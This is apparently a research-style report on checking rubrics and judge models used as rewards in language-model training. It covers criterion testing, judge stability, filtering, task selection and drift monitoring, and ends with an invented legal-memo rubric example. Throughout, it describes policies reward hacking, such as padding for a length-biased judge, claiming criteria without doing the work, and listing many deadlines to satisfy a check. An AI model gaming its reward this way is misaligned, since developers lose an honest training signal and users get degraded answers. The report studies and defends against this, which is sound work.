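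The refined rubrics also delayed reward hacking. The policy's results against a fixed opponent began to fall sharply after about 60 steps with the original medical rubrics, but only after about 160 steps with rubrics refined on four varied pairs of excellent responses. Those refined rubrics raised the trained policy's win rate in the main comparison from 21.7% to 34.4%, while refining on one pair of merely good responses raised it only to 22.4%.

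## Which quality-assurance steps reduce the problem?

Many faults that damage a training run exist before it starts, in the wording of a criterion or the way a judge scores. A developer can find some of them with a few test responses and some expert time. Researchers have rarely measured how much each check helps, so much of the available advice comes from companies' reports of their own practice.

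### Before the judge sees the rubric

According to Mehta and colleagues, rubric writers at Surge AI read several models' responses to the prompt, then write down in their own words what the user wants and why, before they write any criteria. In one example, a user asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article they are reading in Spanish. A rubric writer who took the request at face value might reward lists of beginner's vocabulary. A judge could apply that criterion with perfect consistency, so testing the judge would never expose the mistake. Restating the request takes minutes, but Mehta and colleagues don't measure its effect.

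The author then puts the answer into each factual criterion. This requires no extra judging, but the author has to work out the answer first. The evidence for this step is indirect, mainly that EvoLM's Qwen judges improved when the rubrics were more specific. The main danger is that the answer key is wrong.

A second expert can catch such errors. For ComplexConstraints, Surge AI had a second expert review each rubric independently, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. This kind of review finds more errors if the second expert works blind, first solving the task without the answer key and then grading a few responses without seeing the first expert's verdicts. A solution that differs from the key suggests that the key is wrong or that another approach is valid, while different verdicts on the same response suggest an ambiguous criterion. One founder told Barber and Denain that a blind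 solve also shows whether a task that no model has completed is possible.

Expert review probably takes the most time of these early checks. RuVerBench's double labelling took 12 minutes per criterion, and at that rate one response graded on 20 criteria would take four hours. A one-page memo should take less time. Mehta and colleagues report using expert review but don't compare models trained with and without it.

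### Testing the judge

Surge AI tests every criterion on the judge before using it:

1. The author drafts the criterion and grades a reference response by hand.
2. The judge grades the same response. If the verdicts differ, the author checks whether the wording is ambiguous and revises it.
3. The author edits the response so that the correct verdict changes.
4. The judge grades the edited response, and its verdict has to change too.

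One criterion required a poem to "avoid alliteration". The judge flagged the phrase "his heart" because both words begin with the same letter. Poets usually use a narrower definition, the repetition of consonant sounds at the start of stressed syllables, and "his" is normally unstressed. Once the author added that definition to the criterion, the judge agreed with the hand grades on both passes and failures. An author could test the new wording by changing the phrase to "his heavy heart", which does alliterate. The judge should now pass the original and fail the edit, whereas it would presumably have failed both under the old wording.

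Almost any poem contains two nearby words that start with the same letter. In training, nearly every attempt might therefore have failed the original criterion, leaving no signal, or the policy might have learned to avoid ordinary phrases.

The edit in step 3 catches judges that pass everything. Such a judge agrees with the author whenever the reference response deserves a pass, but it can't get both the original and edited versions right. Two verdicts are still weak evidence, since a judge that picks verdicts at random would get both right a quarter of the time. If the author asks for three verdicts on each version and requires all six to be correct, a random judge would succeed less than 2% of the time.

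Repeated verdicts can also show how stable the judge is across a dataset. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a small test in which a judge graded ten fixed attempts ten times each. Its verdicts on the criteria agreed 98.3% of the time. This average can hide a criterion the judge grades inconsistently. Attempts in the paper's larger sample had about 6.6 criteria each, so ten attempts would have about 66. If the verdicts on two of those 66 split five to five and the rest never changed, the average agreement between two gradings would still be 98.3%. A team should therefore check the flip rate of each criterion separately.

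Running the judge repeatedly on the same response finds only unstable verdicts, so the team also needs to grade more than one response by hand. It should compare its grades with the judge's, using kappa or balanced accuracy as well as raw agreement, and include enough failing responses to show whether the judge is too lenient.

An edit test before training would have exposed GPT-4o-mini's tendency, seen in the MetaRubric experiment, to give credit after the required content had been removed. Whether such testing leads to better trained models is less clear, because Mehta and colleagues leave open which of their design decisions produced their gains. The loop would also take roughly 3,200 hours for Surge AI's 1,000 training prompts, which have a median of 19 criteria, at ten minutes per criterion.

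The same tests can help a team choose between judges, although studies disagree on how much the choice matters. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the medical and science data from *Rubrics as Rewards* with five different judges, and the choice of judge alone produced a substantial spread in scores. *QUBRIC* (2026) reports that three judges led to policies of comparable quality, and that a 32-billion-parameter judge was competitive with a 235-billion-parameter judge and a Claude Sonnet model. It argues that how reliably a judge applies the given rubric matters more than its general ability. If so, clearer rubrics may make the choice of judge less important, but the two studies differ in too many ways to confirm this.

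### Testing the rubric

A rubric can fail even when the judge applies every criterion correctly. Automatic checks of its format are easy to run but catch few problems. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used software to confirm that each criterion appeared in exactly one group and that every weight was positive. The paper notes that these checks don't verify whether a description is factually correct or covers what it should.

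Grading a few responses of known quality tells a team more. The reference solution should receive full marks. If it doesn't, two criteria may conflict, or one may demand a detail that a good answer doesn't need. A second valid solution that takes a different approach should also do well. Bad responses should score close to zero, and a useful set would include:

- a blank page
- a response that claims to meet every criterion but contains none of the required work
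- a fluent response in which the main facts are wrong

*RubricArmor* (2026) shows why the last of these is needed. In one of its examples, a model-written rubric checks only whether the response names the right capital, so a response with another factual error still gets full reward. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows how extra criteria can cause a similar problem. Its rubric has one criterion for the correct answer, Canberra, and two for style. With equal weights, a wrong answer in the requested style gets two thirds of the credit, while a correct answer without that style gets one third.

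Grading five test responses on a 20-criterion rubric takes only 100 verdicts, so most of the work is writing the responses. These examples show that the faults exist, but not how often the test would find them.

#### Removing criteria that add nothing

The next step is to grade a larger sample and look for criteria that duplicate others or always get the same verdict. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark built from real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, filters its criteria using answers from 16 models and verdicts from three judges. It removes a criterion if all 16 models pass it or all 16 fail it, if the two best-scoring models fail it while the worst passes, or if one judge changes its verdict across three identical runs.

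Developers should apply these rules more cautiously in training. A criterion that every attempt fails today may become informative later, and one that every attempt passes may still catch a fault the policy learns later, so it makes sense to set both kinds aside and retest them during the run. The rule about the best and worst models carries a different risk, because the rest of the rubric determines which models count as best. If most criteria reward length, the one criterion that penalises padding could wrongly appear faulty.

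Shen and colleagues improved accuracy by splitting and filtering criteria, which gives this step some empirical support, but an outside test by Yang and colleagues was less favourable. In that test, the equal-weights version of the method averaged 71.6% across nine sets of answer pairs, compared with 71.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the prompt.

#### OpenRubrics' consistency filter

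In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues check model-written rubrics against known preferences. They show a language model a prompt with a better and a worse response and ask for criteria that explain the difference. The model then uses its rubric to choose between the responses. The researchers keep the rubric only if it leads to the right choice in at least half of the pairs for that prompt, and they discard any pair that the model gets wrong.

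The filter catches rubrics that favour the worse response, and it requires one extra judgment per pair. But it is fairly lenient. Many prompts have only one pair, and on those a worthless rubric that left the model guessing would pass half the time. The model might also recognise the better response without using the rubric. A stricter version could test each rubric on eight pairs its author had not seen and require at least seven correct choices. Guessing would pass that test less than 4% of the time.

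Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3-8B models on the filtered data, one to write rubrics and one to judge with them. Together they averaged 70.1 on tests of choosing the better response, compared with 57.7 when Qwen3-8B did both jobs without fine-tuning. The filter, the fine-tuning and the method of writing rubrics from contrasting responses all changed at once, so the filter's share of the 12.4-point gain can't be determined from this comparison. Taking the majority of five judgments raised the average to 73.0. The benefit to a trained policy was smaller. Using the judge to choose training preferences raised a model's HealthBench score from 21.6 to 23.8, while two other reward models raised it to 22.5 and 22.7.

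#### Rubrics on Trial

*Rubrics on Trial* tests whether a proposed criterion makes responses better. Suppose the task is to pick the prime number from 21, 27 and 29, and the proposed criterion is "check the options in at least two separate reasoning steps". A model writes a response that meets the criterion, then edits the response to fail it. The edit removes the reasoning and leaves only the answer, so comparing the two responses makes the criterion look valuable.

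The method therefore adds a second comparison. The model writes the best response it can without meeting the criterion, for example "29 is the only option not divisible by 3", and then edits it to meet the criterion by using two steps. The edited version is no better, so the criterion is unnecessary. Yang and colleagues accept a criterion only if meeting it improves the response in both comparisons.

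One study first tested whether a model could spot a bad criterion by reading the rubric alone. It added a plausible but harmful criterion to standard rubrics and asked two models which version was better.

| Model and what it compared | RubricBench | HealthBench | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, text of the rubrics | 72% | 40% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, responses written to each rubric | 84% | 91% | 73% |
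| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, text of the rubrics | 36% | 15% | 34% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, responses written to each rubric | 77% | 76% | 65% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so in most cases reading the text led the models toward the harmful version. This is a strong reason not to rely on a model's assessment of a rubric, and a human reviewer could plausibly make the same mistake with a criterion that sounds sensible.

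The full method starts with no criteria, then proposes new ones or splits existing ones for up to ten rounds. The table shows how accurately a judge ranked pairs of responses using the resulting rubrics, averaged over the nine sets.

| How the rubric was made | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written directly from the prompt | 71.07% |
| One round of revision, with both comparisons | 73.41% |
| Repeated revision, comparing only the rubrics' text | 74.28% |
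| Repeated revision, without the independently written responses | 76.11% |
| Repeated revision, with only the independently written responses | 77.25% |
| Repeated revision, with both comparisons | 79.24% |

Each comparison contributes, and testing responses instead of reading rubrics accounts for about five points. The best competing method, the refinement method from *Chasing the Tail*, reached 76.01%. The OpenRubrics model for writing rubrics averaged 67.01%, less than direct writing by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is probably a much stronger model.

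Yang and colleagues also trained three small policies with the rubrics. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a model compares responses, Qwen2.5-7B's length-adjusted win rate rose from 29.1% to 38.5%, compared with 31.9% using rubrics written directly from the prompt and 35.7% using the *Chasing the Tail* method. For Qwen3-4B, the three methods' scores differed by only 1.8 points. This is some of the best evidence that testing individual criteria can improve training, but models made most of the judgments.

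The method needs several model calls for every proposed criterion and repeats the process for every prompt. Accuracy largely levelled off in the later rounds while the rubrics and the cost kept growing, so a team should limit the number of rounds. Yang and colleagues also warn that the comparing model may misjudge responses it can't verify, such as complex code, which limits the method on frontier tasks.

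### Choosing tasks

Even with a sound rubric, a policy learns little from a task if every attempt gets the same result. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the policy completes at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the hardest become learnable as the policy improves. Once the pass rate reaches about 70%, a developer might discard the task.

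These are rules of thumb, and the lower and upper limits exist for different reasons. With an all-pass reward and a 3% success rate, only 22% of groups of eight attempts contain both a success and a failure. At a 70% success rate, 94% do, the same as at 30%. A task at 70% still produces plenty of signal, so a developer who drops it is making room for tasks from which the model can learn more.

A pass rate of zero can mean that a task is very hard, that it is impossible, or that its rubric rejects correct work. A task with a true success rate of 3% will produce no successes in 64 attempts about 14% of the time, and in 128 attempts about 2% of the time. A blind solve by an expert helps distinguish these explanations. With a fractional reward, the team should also check how often rewards differ within a group of attempts, because attempts that all fail may still meet different criteria.

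The interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, though especially complex software tasks can, in rare cases, cost $20,000. For comparison, Barber and Denain cite an estimate from Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, that developers spend about $2,400 on computing per task in reinforcement learning. If a second expert's review cost $200 per task, it would pay for itself in saved computing alone if it prevented one wasted task in 12. The interviews appear to date from around the start of 2026, so prices may have changed since.

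Judging can cost far less than expert time. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a model on about 320 instruction-following prompts with an average of 7.4 criteria each, and judging cost about $12 in total for five passes through the prompts. Judging long agent transcripts would cost much more.

Quality assurance depends on supervision as well as money. One founder told Barber and Denain that managing experts and checking their work was harder than finding them, and a researcher they interviewed worried about contractors using language models to do the job. A check may therefore provide less protection than it appears to if experts can skip or automate it.

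### During training

The policy changes as it learns, so the checks have to continue throughout training. At regular intervals, a team can grade new attempts with a stronger judge that isn't used to compute the reward. This catches a policy that is learning to exploit the training judge. There is good evidence that it works as a warning. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the reward from the weak training judge kept rising after scores from a panel of stronger models had stopped improving.

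To test whether an improvement depends on the judge, both judges have to grade the same responses. In Rao and Callison-Burch's run, the average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the prompts to 0.825 in the third, then declined. They checked the improvement by grading the original and trained models with a different judge, GPT-5.4-mini, but they also generated new responses for this test. They therefore couldn't separate the effect of the new judge from that of the new responses, and they call the result inconclusive.

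The sample also has to be large enough. Suppose scores vary between attempts with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 200 attempts at each check, a fall of less than about four points could easily be due to chance. The weak-judge policy in the medical experiments lost only 1.6 points after its peak, and detecting that loss would require about 1,250 attempts per check. Using the same prompts each time reduces the number of attempts needed, because differences between prompts partly cancel.

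People should also read some of the attempts, since two judges can make the same mistake and both will miss faults that the rubric doesn't cover. Surge AI compared responses from before and after training, looking for empty claims to have met a criterion and for padding that exploits a judge's preference for length. The company reports no systematic loss of quality, but doesn't say how many responses its staff read. Average response length is easy to track and can provide another warning. In the *QUBRIC* experiments, the Sonnet judge rewarded longer responses, and the policy trained with it hit the length limit more often.

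#### Tracking verdicts on a fixed set

A fixed set of responses can show whether the grading itself has changed. Shan and Shao propose measuring the drift of criterion *c* at training step *t* as

$$\mathrm{Drift}(c_k, t) = 1 - \mathrm{corr}\big(s_t(c_k, x, y),\; s_0(c_k, x, y)\big)$$

Here *s*ₜ is the criterion's score for response *y* to prompt *x* at step *t*, and *s*₀ is its score at the start. The correlation is taken over all responses in the set, so drift is 0 if their order hasn't changed. Shan and Shao suggest anchoring the scores to a strong, fixed judge or to human grades. When drift passes a threshold, the team rewrites the rubric or asks people to audit it. Shan and Shao state that nobody has validated the measure yet.

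Measuring drift on a fixed set can't detect tricks that the policy learns later, even though Shan and Shao count a policy's gaming of the criteria among the causes of drift. If the judge and the rubric also stay the same, measured drift will be close to zero however badly the policy behaves. The measure is more useful when the judge changes, as in DeepSeek-V4, where the policy is also the judge, or when a provider updates the model behind the judge.

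The threshold also needs care, because drift depends on the judge's initial pass rate as well as on how many verdicts change. If a judge passes 50 of 100 responses and later changes ten verdicts, five in each direction, drift is 0.2. If it had initially passed 95, the same number of changes in each direction would give a drift of 1.05. Shan and Shao therefore recommend setting the threshold relative to each criterion's starting point. For pass/fail criteria, a team could also count the changed verdicts.

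#### Acting on disagreement

Before a training run begins, a team should decide what would make it stop the run, because stopping is harder once the reward is rising. For example, the team could pause the run when the training judge's score has risen and the stronger judge's has fallen at two checks in a row. It would then return to the last checkpoint before the fall, read the attempts on which the judges disagree most, and rewrite the criteria responsible. Randomly dropping criteria from the reward can make the fall smaller, but the team still has to watch for it. No published comparison shows which stopping rule works best.

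Training can also use disagreement between judges to adjust the reward directly. *Judging the Judges* combines several judges, gives more weight to the more confident ones, and leaves out of the update any attempts on which they disagree strongly. Models trained this way outperformed those trained with any single judge on HealthBench and GPQA-Diamond. Averaging the judges' scores did not beat the best single judge, so adding judges is not enough without a way to handle their disagreements. The method multiplies the computation needed for judging, and it can't remove mistakes that all the judges make confidently.

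### One rubric before and after

The memo about charging interest to the builder and the householder can serve as an invented example of all the steps together. Suppose the lawyer starts with this rubric:

| Original criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Names the right statute, applies it correctly to both contracts and flags the deadline for a claim | 4 |
| Bases its advice on the correct legislation | 2 |
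| Uses a professional tone | 2 |
| Advises clearly whether to claim interest | 1 |
| Makes no recommendation until the client confirms the payment dates | 1 |

She restates that the client wants to know who owes interest, on what basis, and by when the company must claim. The last two criteria conflict, so she replaces them with a request to confirm the payment dates before calculating the sum. She then splits the bundled criterion and adds answer keys. In the key for the householder, she writes that the company can't charge interest, because the 1998 Act doesn't cover that contract. A second lawyer solves the task blind and finds that clause 9 of the householder's contract allows interest anyway, so they correct the key.

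Next she tests the judge. Her reference memo passes the criterion "flags the deadline", but so does an edited copy that mentions a deadline without giving the date. She adds the date to the criterion, and the edited copy now fails. She then runs 64 trial attempts. Every memo has a professional tone, so she sets that criterion aside. She deletes the criterion about the correct legislation because it always gets the same verdict as the one that names the statute. Three of the 64 memos meet all the remaining criteria, a pass rate of about 5%, so she keeps the task.

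| Revised criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Names the 1998 Act as the basis for charging the builder interest | 4 |
| Says that only clause 9 of the contract allows interest from the householder | 3 |
| Gives 14 March 2031 as the deadline for a claim | 2 |
| Asks the client to confirm the payment dates before calculating the sum | 1 |

She grades four test responses with both rubrics:

| Test response | Original rubric | Revised rubric |
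|---|---|---|
| Reference memo | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Reference memo without the deadline | 0.5 or 0.9, depending on the judge | 0.8 |
| Confident memo with the wrong law, conclusions and deadline | 0.3 | 0 |
| Blank page | 0.1 | 0 |

The original rubric could not give the reference memo full marks, because no memo could meet both conflicting criteria. It also gave the blank page credit for making no recommendation.

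Partway through training, the training judge's average score keeps rising while a stronger judge's average score falls. The lawyer reads the memos that the two judges score differently and finds that the policy now lists six possible deadlines, including 14 March 2031. She changes the criterion to "gives 14 March 2031 as the only deadline for a claim" and checks that the judge fails a memo with several dates. The team then restarts from the last checkpoint before the two averages diverged.
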